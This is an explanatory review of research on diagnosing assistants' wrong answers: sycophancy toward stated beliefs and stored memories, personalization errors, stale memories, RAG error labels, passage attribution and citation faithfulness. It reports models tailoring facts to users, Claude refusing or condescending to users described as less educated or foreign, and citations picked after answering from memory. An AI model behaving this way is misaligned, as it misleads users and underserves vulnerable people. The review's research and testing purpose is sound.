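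Selective evidence can mislead the user even if every statement in it is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people used GPT-5.1 to help them work out a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers, which was that all three had to be even. When the chatbot behaved as usual, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it showed random sequences that fit the rule. For people who guessed "increases by two", another example like 8, 10, 12 only made the guess look better, and they needed a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 to see that it was wrong. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports a related effect when people run their own narrow searches on Google and ChatGPT. Prompting people to correct for it did little, but giving them broader results helped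 them update their beliefs.

To tell a biased search from deference to the user, an investigator could save the pages that a live assistant finds for "Who heads this government?" and for "Adler is still prime minister, right?", then pair each set of pages with each question in new chats with search turned off. If the pages from the second search produce the wrong answer, "Adler", even with the neutral question, the search is enough to explain the error. If the pages from the neutral search produce the correct answer, "Berg", with the neutral question but "Adler" with the leading one, the model has tailored its answer to the user.

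## Experiments that change who the user appears to be

An assistant can also tailor its answer to a user who has stated no belief. Suppose it saved the memory "volunteered for Adler's campaign" from a chat, and months later the user asks only "Who heads this government?" If the memory leads the assistant to answer "Adler", comparing neutral and leading questions would not reveal the memory's influence, because this question is neutral.

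*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all store memories, and that extracted system prompts suggest such assistants usually add a fixed set of them to the model's input at the start of each conversation. The input would then mention the campaign even if the user asked for a recipe.

Other cues include location, language, a list of preferences, and signs of education or politics. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) studies cues in how users write. Some cues can cause errors even when nobody wants a false answer. For example, according to *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), a preference for short answers can make a model cut reasoning steps it needs and get facts wrong.

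### Factual questions with the user's history attached

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a benchmark built from the chat histories of 500 users. Each user gets one question that requires their chat history and one about public facts that does not. A program picks factual questions on topics similar to those in the user's past chats, but whose answers are not in those chats. For example, a user who often discussed film festivals might get a question about who directed a particular film.

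The researchers tested three small open models on half of the 1,000 questions. They supplied the history either as retrieved chats or as one of three kinds of summary or profile. The models answered only between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly. With retrieved chats, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.8%, Qwen2.5 14B 30.0% and Qwen2.5 7B 40.4%.

The main results include no scores without history, so they do not show directly how far accuracy fell. The strictest version of the correction described below allows a rough estimate, because it cancels the effect of the history at one layer of the model. With it, factual scores were 75–86% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method, and 58% in the other. By that estimate, adding the history lowered most models' scores by 40 points or more.

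Much of that loss may come from the prompts. The prompt used with retrieved chats tells the model to "answer the question based on the relevant chat history". A model that follows this instruction may reply that the chats don't contain the answer, or infer one from them anyway. Sun and colleagues define a personalization-induced hallucination as any answer that is right without the history but wrong with it, so errors caused by following the instruction count too.

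Their simulation of learning, in which small models played students and larger ones played teachers, has the same problem. Students of personalized teachers were about 10.5% less accurate on average. But ordinary teachers were prompted to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while personalized teachers were prompted to give a concise answer based on the chat history.

#### The detector and the correction

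The correction works on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next one. Sun and colleagues first find the layer where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 25.

At that layer they train a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1. The positive examples are factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, and the negative examples are personal questions that it got right only because of the history. A high *p* therefore means the history is probably harming the answer.

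Let *h* be the hidden state without the history and *h′* the state with it. There are three versions of the correction:

- **Hard:** if *p* reaches a threshold, replace *h′* with *h*.
- **Soft:** replace *h′* with *h′* + γ(*p* − 0.5)*s*. Here *s* is the average state for correct factual answers minus the average state for correct personal answers, and γ sets the strength.
- **Mixed:** use the soft version below the threshold and the hard version above it.

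For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chats, the soft version raised factual accuracy from 8.8% to 31.2%, the hard version to 80.8% and the mixed version to 80.4%. The hard version also lowered accuracy on personal questions from 35.6% to 25.6%, while the mixed version left it almost unchanged at 34.8%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that personalization becomes entangled with the model's representation of facts. The probe is weak evidence for this, because it could do well just by distinguishing questions about the world from questions about the user. If so, ignoring the chat history on questions about the world would be enough to restore accuracy. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) concludes instead, from tests of Llama 3.3 70B, that identity cues change which answer the model expresses but do not distort its underlying knowledge. That work concerns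 identity cues, not long chat histories, so both accounts could be right.

### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They tested GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for users whose biographies suggested they were not native English speakers. Accuracy dropped most when the biography also suggested the user was less educated.

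One experiment paired biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
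| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score depended heavily on the biography, differing by 25.5 points between the two Iranian users. Llama did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, which suggests that any biography disrupted it. On TruthfulQA, the same four biographies raised Llama's score from 44.1% to as much as 50.1%.

Refusals account for part of Claude's lower scores. Across the study, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

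Some of Claude's replies also suggest that it was playing the role of the user instead of answering them. Given the biography of a Texan who repairs cars and whittles wood, it replied to a biology question in dialect, declining to answer and describing its expertise as car repair and whittling. If Claude took the biography as a role, it may have given the answers it expected such a person to give. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that training may be responsible, because human raters with little expertise tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

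All three models are now old, and they differed so much from one another that the results are weak evidence about current assistants. A replication would need to count refusals separately and present the description as a stored memory, so that the model is less likely to treat it as a role.

### Memories that favor a wrong answer

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested newer models with memories that point toward a particular wrong answer. Some questions ask for facts that the user's preferences should not affect, such as whether a city the user likes is a country's capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of these questions correctly without memories, but only 56.3–63.4% with seven memory systems. The share of questions on which it gave the wrong answer favored by the memory rose from 18.7% to 32.0–42.7%.

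Asking "Are you sure?" generally lowered accuracy. DeepSeek's average across the benchmark's tasks fell by 9.9 to 27.7 points, depending on how the model received the memories. Telling the model to use memories only when appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it made the model worse at tasks that called for personalization.

*PersistBench* found much higher failure rates on 200 prompts designed to elicit memory-induced sycophancy. The median across 18 models was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%. These rates are not estimates of everyday behavior, because a search program selected prompts that made other models fail, and a prompt counted as a failure if any one of three answers deferred to the user's stored views or traits. Disabling memory substantially reduced the failures.

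Pulipaka and colleagues also tried withholding memories that did not closely match the question. The strictest filter cut the average failure rate on these prompts from 88% to 14%. But on questions that needed a memory, failures rose from 20% to 97%.

### Distraction, a different search, or adjustment to the person

If an assistant becomes less accurate when it has a user profile, the extra text may have distracted it, the profile may have changed the search, or the model may have tailored the content to the user. An experiment needs a separate control for each explanation.

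An experimenter can test for distraction by replacing the profile with unrelated text of the same length. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of real chats from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not suggest any wrongdoing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, unrelated chats raised the share of such replies by 9 percentage points and the student's own chats raised it by 12, so most of the effect of the real chats may have come from simply adding text.

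A short memory profile drawn from the same chats raised it by 45 points, which distraction can hardly explain. But the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalize, which may have mattered more than the facts about the student. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the chats or the profile. These questions were about advice, and the same control would be useful for factual questions. In PFQABench, an experimenter could pair each question with another user's history, which would keep the amount of text similar but make the history less related to the question's topic.

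None of the experiments above included a live web search, where memories and the user's location and language can shape the query. The effect of language may help explain why the assistants in the BBC-based audit did worst in Hindi. To test whether the profile changed the search, an experimenter supplies the same saved pages with and without the profile, as in the test for leading questions. Similarly, if a question translated into Hindi gets the right answer once the pages are the same, the error came from the search rather than from tailoring to Hindi speakers.

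An experimenter can test whether the model tailors its answer to the user by adding a profile that implies the opposite wish. In the running example, one memory would be "volunteered for Adler's campaign" and the other "volunteered for the campaign to remove Adler". Both contain his name, so if both make the answer "Adler" more common, the name itself is probably responsible. If only the supporter's memory does, the model is tailoring its answer to the user. The paired test that Xiang and colleagues ran before building their benchmark doesn't allow this comparison, because the added memory always pointed to a wrong answer.

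There is some evidence that models adjust their answers to the user. Claude Opus scored 78.2% on TruthfulQA without a user biography, 81.0–82.2% with biographies of highly educated Chinese users and 72.3–75.8% with biographies of highly educated Iranian users. Distraction alone would probably not raise scores for one group and lower them for another, though the biographies also differed in wording. Jain and colleagues found that explanations of political topics moved closer to the user's views only when the model could infer those views from the chats. Such explanations can differ in emphasis without containing a false statement.

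### Outdated memories of the user

Sometimes the outdated fact is about the user. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user lives in Seattle, but the user has since moved to Portland, Oregon. When the user asks "Who is my governor?", the assistant names the governor of Washington. The model isn't deferring to the user, and it may know who both current governors are, but the error looks like tailoring because the answer changes with the user's profile while the news stays the same. Asking "Who is the governor of Oregon?" in a new chat would show whether the outdated address was the only problem.

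*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. For direct changes like this, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an acceptable answer 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 35% and 2%.

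Other scenarios need a longer inference, and some of the expected answers are debatable. In one, a user living in Portland reports a bark scorpion in their boot. The model is expected to conclude that the user has moved to a different climate, but they could be on holiday.

Finding the newer remark is often not enough to produce a correct answer. LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues examined in detail, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, yet 99% of the answers in those cases were wrong. One reason is that LightMem had rarely marked the old memory as outdated when the new one arrived. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an old memory can remain highly relevant to a question, so a search based on relevance keeps returning it. Deleting the old memory is not always right, because it may still be a valid record of the past.

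A memory can also be wrong from the start. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a system that hears that a user's friend felt better after taking ibuprofen and stores the general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches. The paper reports that 97.7% of errors on questions that the conversation could not settle arose when the system wrote the memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of errors arose because the system failed to retrieve the right memory or ranked it too low. To investigate a suspected case of tailoring, it therefore helps to read the stored memories, correct any that are false or outdated, and ask again in a new chat.

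### Varying the user, the fact and the evidence together

None of these studies varies the user, the recency of the fact and the retrieved evidence in one experiment. Xiang and colleagues come closest. Qwen3-8B was right 36.4% of the time when one memory system gave it both the relevant evidence and a conflicting memory, compared with 70.0% when it received only the evidence. But it received only the evidence in just 3.3% of cases, and these may have been easier, since the system's output determined which cases they were. The conflicts were also about things like whether a user's favorite laptop had better specifications than another model, not recent news.

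A fuller experiment would cross two user memories (one favoring Adler, one unrelated) with two dates for the change of government (before and after the model's cutoff) and two retrieved pages (current and outdated). If the memory favoring Adler made "Adler" a more common answer only when the page was outdated, a better search would probably prevent the error. If it did so even with the current page, and mainly for changes after the cutoff, the memory would be reinforcing what the model had learned in training. If the date made no difference, outdated knowledge would be a less likely explanation. Testing a memory opposing Adler could then show whether the model was responding to his name or to the user's wishes.

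## Tracing a wrong answer to a pipeline stage, a passage or a training text

In the experiments above, the investigator changes the evidence or the user and asks the question again. The investigator can also work backwards from one finished run, using its search queries, retrieved passages and answer, to find the stage that failed, the passage that led to the answer, or the training text from which the model learned the wrong name.

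### Labels for the stage that failed

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores retrieval and generation separately. A language model splits both the correct answer and the assistant's answer into individual claims, then checks which retrieved passages support each claim. Suppose an assistant answers "Adler" after retrieving five passages: an article about Berg's swearing-in, an August profile naming Adler, and three on other subjects. The table gives the scores for this run and for one where the assistant gives the same answer but the search doesn't return the profile. The first two scores measure retrieval and the other six measure generation.

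| Score | What it counts | With the profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Correct claims that the passages support | 100% | 100% |
| Context precision | Passages that support a correct claim | 20% | 25% |
| Context utilization | Correct claims in the passages that reach the answer | 0% | 0% |
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer that the passages support | 100% | 0% |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Wrong claims from a passage that also supports a correct one | 0% | 0% |
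| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Wrong claims from a passage that supports no correct one | 100% | 0% |
| Hallucination | Wrong claims that no passage supports | 0% | 100% |
| Self-knowledge | Correct claims that no passage supports | 0% | 0% |

Without the profile, the name "Adler" probably came from the model's weights. That would make it a stale-memory error, but RAGChecker counts it as hallucination because it compares the answer only with the passages and the correct answer. To tell the two apart, a grader also needs a list of answers that used to be correct, like those in the changed-fact benchmarks.

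RAGChecker requires a known correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't. It defines context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition to 115 difficult examples, its results matched human labels on 93% of them. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%.

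The definition requires only a plausible answer, which may be false. An August profile naming Adler is therefore sufficient context for "Who heads this government?", even if the question is asked in December. If the context also includes the article about Berg, the two sources contradict each other, and the context is sufficient only if it contains enough information to choose between them. So the test can detect missing evidence but not outdated evidence.

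Insufficient context does not prove that poor retrieval caused an error either. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Retrieved text also made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

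#### Sixteen error types

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sort errors into 16 types across four stages, including chunking, which cuts documents into passages, and reranking, which reorders the retrieved passages and drops the lowest-ranked ones. Their automatic classifier, RAGEC, labelled 832 wrong answers to 3,108 English questions about companies, court cases and medical records. The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries, retrieved more passages, passed more of them to the model, and reran the questions.

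| Stage | Error types | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Passages too small, too large, or cut off from their context | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | Missed passage, loosely related passage, match on keywords only | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | Needed passage dropped, irrelevant passage ranked high | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | Failure to abstain, fabrication, overreliance on memory, incomplete answer, misinterpretation, answer to a different question, wrong order of events, wrong number | 272 | 288 |

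Errors fell in the three stages the researchers changed but not in the one they left alone, which suggests that the labels are useful for a whole system. The labels are much less reliable for a single answer. The researchers labelled 377 errors by hand, and RAGEC's labels matched theirs on the stage for 57.8% of the errors and on the type for 40.3%. Always choosing "retrieval", the most common human label, would have matched the stage for 43%.

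The scheme also has no label for an outdated page, because Leung and colleagues deliberately excluded faults in the document collection. The closest label to outdated knowledge is overreliance on memory, which RAGEC gave to only 4 of the 832 errors. But the model was unlikely to know anything about these companies and court cases from training. On questions about Wikipedia articles, RAGEC gave the label to 46 of 1,222 errors.

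#### Retrieval failures and utilization failures

Fewer categories make labelling easier. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used three:

- **Retrieval failure:** the system did not supply enough information, either because the search missed it or because the system had never stored it in enough detail.
- **Utilization failure:** the system retrieved at least one relevant item and the model still answered wrongly.
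- **Hallucination:** the answer directly contradicts the retrieved items.

In one test, GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations, using each combination of three storage methods and three search methods. Depending on the combination, retrieval failures affected 11–46% of all questions, failures to use retrieved information 4–8%, and hallucinations 0.4–1.4%. The search method affected accuracy more than the storage method did. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the best search method.

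A language model assigned the labels, and human annotators checked 200 of them. The paper gives the accuracy as 85%, but its results table shows 176 matches out of 200, or 88%. Labelling all 200 as retrieval failures would have been 77% accurate. The model correctly labelled 147 of 154 retrieval failures but only 23 of 39 utilization failures, and it labelled the other 16 as retrieval failures. The true share of utilization failures is therefore probably somewhat higher than reported, though not by enough to change the main result. The study concerns an assistant's record of past conversations, so its rates are weak evidence about web search.

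These schemes define "hallucination" differently. If an assistant reads only the article about Berg and answers "Adler", RAGChecker counts the answer as a hallucination because no passage supports the name. Yuan, Su and Yao would count it as one because it contradicts the passage. Under Leung and colleagues' scheme, it could be overreliance on memory. It therefore helps to check the definitions before comparing hallucination rates from different studies.

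### How the order of the questions changes the label

In most schemes, each error goes through a fixed series of checks that ends at the first fault found. When an error has two faults, its label therefore depends on the order of the checks. Suppose a user asks who heads the government, and the assistant searches for "Adler government". The first four results are about Adler and the fifth is the article about Berg's swearing-in, and the assistant answers "Adler".

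| Order | First question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward from the answer | Did the model receive a passage with the right answer? | Yes | Generation error |
| Forward from the question | Did the query match the question? | No, it added "Adler" | Retrieval error |

Both labels describe a real fault, and fixing either fault might have prevented the error. Finding out which fix would have been enough requires repeating the run with one fault fixed, as in the passage-delivery experiments.

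RAGEC works backward through the pipeline, whereas the human annotators named the earliest faulty stage. This may explain some of their disagreements. Of the 161 errors that the annotators attributed to retrieval, RAGEC attributed 40 to generation. Leung and colleagues also tried a classifier that worked forward, and it agreed with the annotators less often (47.5%). But it had less information at each stage and could not recognize chunking errors, so the result does not show which order is better.

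The diagnosis also depends on how much evidence counts as enough. *RAGExplorer* (2026) gives each wrong answer one primary label and sets the threshold for its retrieval check at 70% of the needed evidence, because systems can often answer correctly from part of it. RAGEC sets the threshold at 50%. If the model received 60% of the evidence, its answer would pass RAGEC's check but fail *RAGExplorer*'s.

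When the evidence is insufficient, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a failure of the search engine from a query that rested on a wrong assumption and so was unlikely to find the right evidence. This distinction is useful when a user's mistake enters the query. In the example above, though, the check would never run, because the search results included the article about Berg.

#### Labelling every stage

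Another approach is to label each stage separately. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) do this with RAGLog, a tool that reads the records of every call between the parts of a system and doesn't need correct answers for comparison. They studied 1,500 runs of five open-source systems. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer. For example, a chatbot's search may miss the definition of "GDPR", but the chatbot may still explain correctly what "GDPR" stands for because the model learned it in training. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% had a fault before the model wrote the answer.

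RAGLog's F1 score on these runs was 0.73. F1 is high only if a tool finds most of the faulty stages and raises few false alarms. Two general coding agents given the same logs, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.58 and 0.52 and missed more than half of the faulty stages. The researchers also deliberately inserted faults, and when such a fault took effect, RAGLog flagged the right stage 90% of the time. Even a correct flag does not prove that the fault changed the answer, since many faulty runs still succeeded.

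#### Faults early in a long search

Stage labels are harder to assign when an assistant searches several times, because an early fault changes the later queries. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted a fault, such as an outdated or irrelevant passage, at a known step and let the assistant continue. They then tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify that step.

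One method, modelled on *Doctor-RAG*, names the first step whose passages contain too little of the correct answer. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 on three-step questions, it correctly located 91% of the failures that began at the first step and none of those that began later. It scored 91% because it named the first step in 96% of all cases, not because it could diagnose the fault. Two other methods located 25–48% of the later faults. One had a language model read the whole record, and the other repaired one step at a time to see whether the answer improved.

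A second experiment came closer to the case of an outdated page by changing a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage. For 51 failures that began at the second step, the language model identified the right step 49% of the time and the repair method 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. All these methods had the correct answer, which someone investigating a live product may not have.

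### Attributing an answer to passages

A stage label does not identify the passage that misled the model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for this that measures which passages caused the model to write a statement, as opposed to which passages support it. It has four steps:

1. Divide the retrieved text into *d* sources, such as sentences or passages.
2. Create random versions of the text, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
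3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would write its original answer.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sources kept. The coefficient of each source is its attribution score.

Let *vᵢ* be 1 if a version keeps source *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *p*(*v*) be the probability of the original answer. The linear model is

log [*p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w_d v_d*

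The left side is the log-odds of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because a straight line can go below 0 or above 1, which a probability cannot. They choose *b* and the scores *w* to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w_d*|). The penalty sets most small scores to exactly zero, which is useful because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one of their examples, 32 random versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer once.

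#### A worked example with three passages

Suppose the assistant answers "Adler" after reading three passages. A is the August profile naming Adler, B is the article about Berg, and C describes the country's climate. Each passage can be included or left out, which gives only eight combinations, so an investigator can test them all. Here C makes no difference, which leaves four distinct results, one for each combination of A and B.

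| Passages kept (with or without C) | Probability of "Adler" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 2 |
| A only | 95% | 3 |
| B only | 27% | −1 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 |

Adding A raises the log-odds by 3 whether or not B is present, and adding B lowers them by 1. The scores are therefore *w*_A = 3, *w*_B = −1 and *w*_C = 0, with *b* = 0. (The penalty would move the first two slightly closer to zero.) The profile was the main reason for the wrong answer, and the article about Berg made that answer less likely. Because *b* = 0, the model would answer "Adler" half the time with no passages, so its memory also favors the old name to some extent.

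The method performed well when one source had a strong effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on texts with a planted instruction meant to hijack the answer, and it ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. An outdated passage that overturns a correct answer should also rank high.

Some statements can get no score even though they depend on a passage. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source for the birth date may hardly change the second sentence's probability. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

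#### When several passages carry the same fact

The linear model fails when two passages contain the same information, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose A and D are both old profiles naming Adler, and either is enough to produce the answer. The log-odds of "Adler" are 3 if the context includes A, D or both, and −3 if it includes neither.

Removing one profile at a time changes nothing, so a simple leave-one-out test would give both a score of zero. ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each profile a score of 3. A single profile would have scored 6, so the two split the credit. With *m* identical copies, each gets 6/2^(*m*−1). Five copies would get less than 0.4 each, and the penalty might reduce that to zero. An old fact often appears on many pages, so the outdated sources that jointly caused an error may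 each look harmless.

An investigator can detect the problem by leaving a few random versions out of the fit and checking the model's predictions for them. In the example with two profiles, the linear model is off by 1.5 in every case. It predicts log-odds of 4.5 with both profiles, for instance, when the actual value is 3.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated facts matter. They took questions about long reports, each with the answer's location marked, and searched the reports for other places that contained the same fact. They found such a copy for about 20% of the questions in their main sample. They then hid the evidence for questions that four models had answered correctly. When they hid only the marked location, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they hid every known copy. A test that hid only the marked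 location would have wrongly suggested that most of these answers did not depend on the document.

GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% of these questions correctly with every known copy hidden. The correct answers may have come from its training or from guesswork, or the annotators may have missed some copies. Hiding all the copies shows whether an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model used. If two outdated pages both name Adler, hiding them cannot show which one led to the wrong answer, though this may not matter for fixing the error.

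Grouping the copies solves part of the problem. When the researchers hid all the copies that a program had found, they recovered 78% of the effect of hiding those that the annotators had marked. *CUE-R* (2026) found a related effect for questions with two supporting passages, where removing both did far more damage than removing either one. An investigator who suspects outdated pages should therefore remove all the pages with the old name together before concluding that the name came from the model's memory.

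#### Later methods

Several later methods try to avoid running the model many times. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns to interpret the model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. The learning is needed because simply averaging attention came close to ContextCite for one model in the original ContextCite tests but did poorly for another. According to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), AttriBoT (2025) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out testing, and ARC-JSD (2026) measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible words change when a sentence is removed.

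### Tracing an answer to training text

If no passage explains the answer, the next step is to search the training data. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo models for phrases that match the answer word for word. It shows the longest and most distinctive matches, along with the documents that contain them. For an answer such as "Adler has led the government since 2021", it might return a news article from 2023.

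A match like this supports stale memory because it shows that the model could have learned the old fact, but it does not prove that the answer came from this document, or from memory at all. Adler was in office for years, so a large collection of web text would contain his name and title many times, regardless of what caused the December error. The assistant may also have read an outdated page during its search, and the training data may contain a copy of that page. The model may also have learned the fact from texts that word it differently, which a word-for-word search would miss.

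It also helps to search the training data for Berg, and for the wrong name together with the office. If many texts report Berg's appointment, the model had a chance to learn the new fact, so a missing update is a less likely explanation. If none do, the training cutoff is a more likely cause. If the assistant answered "Castel" and no training text describes Castel as head of government, hallucination becomes more likely, though a wrong source in the search results could still explain the name.

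#### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training text instead of looking for matching words. They address the question of how the probability of an answer would change if one text had counted slightly more in training. For a training text *z* and an answer *a*, the estimate is

influence(*z*, *a*) ≈ ∇log *p*(*a*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇log *p*(*z*)

Each ∇ term is a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the probability of *a* or *z*. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse adjusts for how easily training moves each weight. The influence is positive if training on *z* changes the weights in a way that also makes *a* more likely.

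Nobody can calculate *H*⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of parameters. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues developed an approximation and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a text's influence fell to almost nothing when the order of its key phrases was reversed. So a document can contain the right fact but have had little effect on the answer, and a search for matching facts would not reveal this.

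Influence functions describe the effect of giving a training text slightly more or less weight, and removing the text entirely may have a different effect. They also have the same difficulty with copies as passage attribution. If ten thousand articles name Adler, each may have a tiny influence even though the model learned the name from them collectively. Datamodels, a related method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew on for ContextCite, predict a model's output from which examples were included in its training. Fitting them requires training many models on different subsets of the data, which is impractical for the largest models.

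Outsiders cannot do any of this for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, because their developers do not publish the full training data or the weights. An outsider can run the search on an open model that makes the same mistake, but the two models may have learned the old fact from different texts, or one of them may have made the mistake for another reason.

### What a citation can show

Users of a live assistant usually see only one kind of attribution, the links the assistant attaches to its answer. These links are weak evidence of where the answer came from. In the EBU study, for example, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope while citing a page that reported his death.

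Sometimes the link itself is wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the Tow Center's 2025 test of eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

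The tools often gave incorrect or speculative answers instead of declining. Some invented web addresses or cited republished copies of an article, and paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations. The test measured whether a tool could identify the source of a given text, so it does not show how often citations are wrong in ordinary answers, and the tools are more than a year old. The results still show why an investigator should open each link before treating it as evidence.

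#### Citations chosen after the answer

A working link to a page that supports the answer can still be misleading, because the model may have answered from memory and then picked a page that agreed. Abbas and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also influenced the model to make it. They call a correct but unfaithful citation "post-rationalisation", a term they take from Wallat and colleagues (2025).

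Abbas and colleagues measured how often models answer from memory by changing the retrieved passages. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and a model that repeated the original had used its memory. In the running example, an investigator could save the pages behind the answer "Adler", replace his name throughout with an invented one such as "Dorn", and repeat the question. The answer "Dorn" would suggest that the model was using the pages, while "Adler" would suggest that the name came from its weights. The name has to be replaced in page titles too. When Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, they counted about twice as many answers as coming from memory.

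The researchers tested six open models on 800 questions each. The share of claims from memory was lowest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 1.2%. It was 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share also depended on how implausible the false value was. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2–5 years to 17.6% when they moved them by 120–200 years.

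These rates cover only cases where the passages contradict the model's memory. When the two agree, the test cannot show how often the answer came from memory. Larger models may also detect the false value. In about a quarter of its runs, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but added the true one and said the source seemed wrong.

Models cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for other claims. The four larger models cited sources for 89–100% of their claims from memory. A citation therefore does not show that the assistant used its search results.

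#### Checking whether the page supports the claim

The usual check on a citation is to have a second model judge whether the page supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that this check could not distinguish between claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5, and the check scored 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B when the second model read only the cited page.

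They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement is bound to pass. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in everyday use, but it does not explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. The cited page therefore never contained the value in a claim from memory, and the checking model failed to detect the mismatch. A plain text search for the date would have caught it. Such a search is worth doing first for recent facts, because a page that names Berg cannot be the source of "Adler" unless it also mentions Adler.

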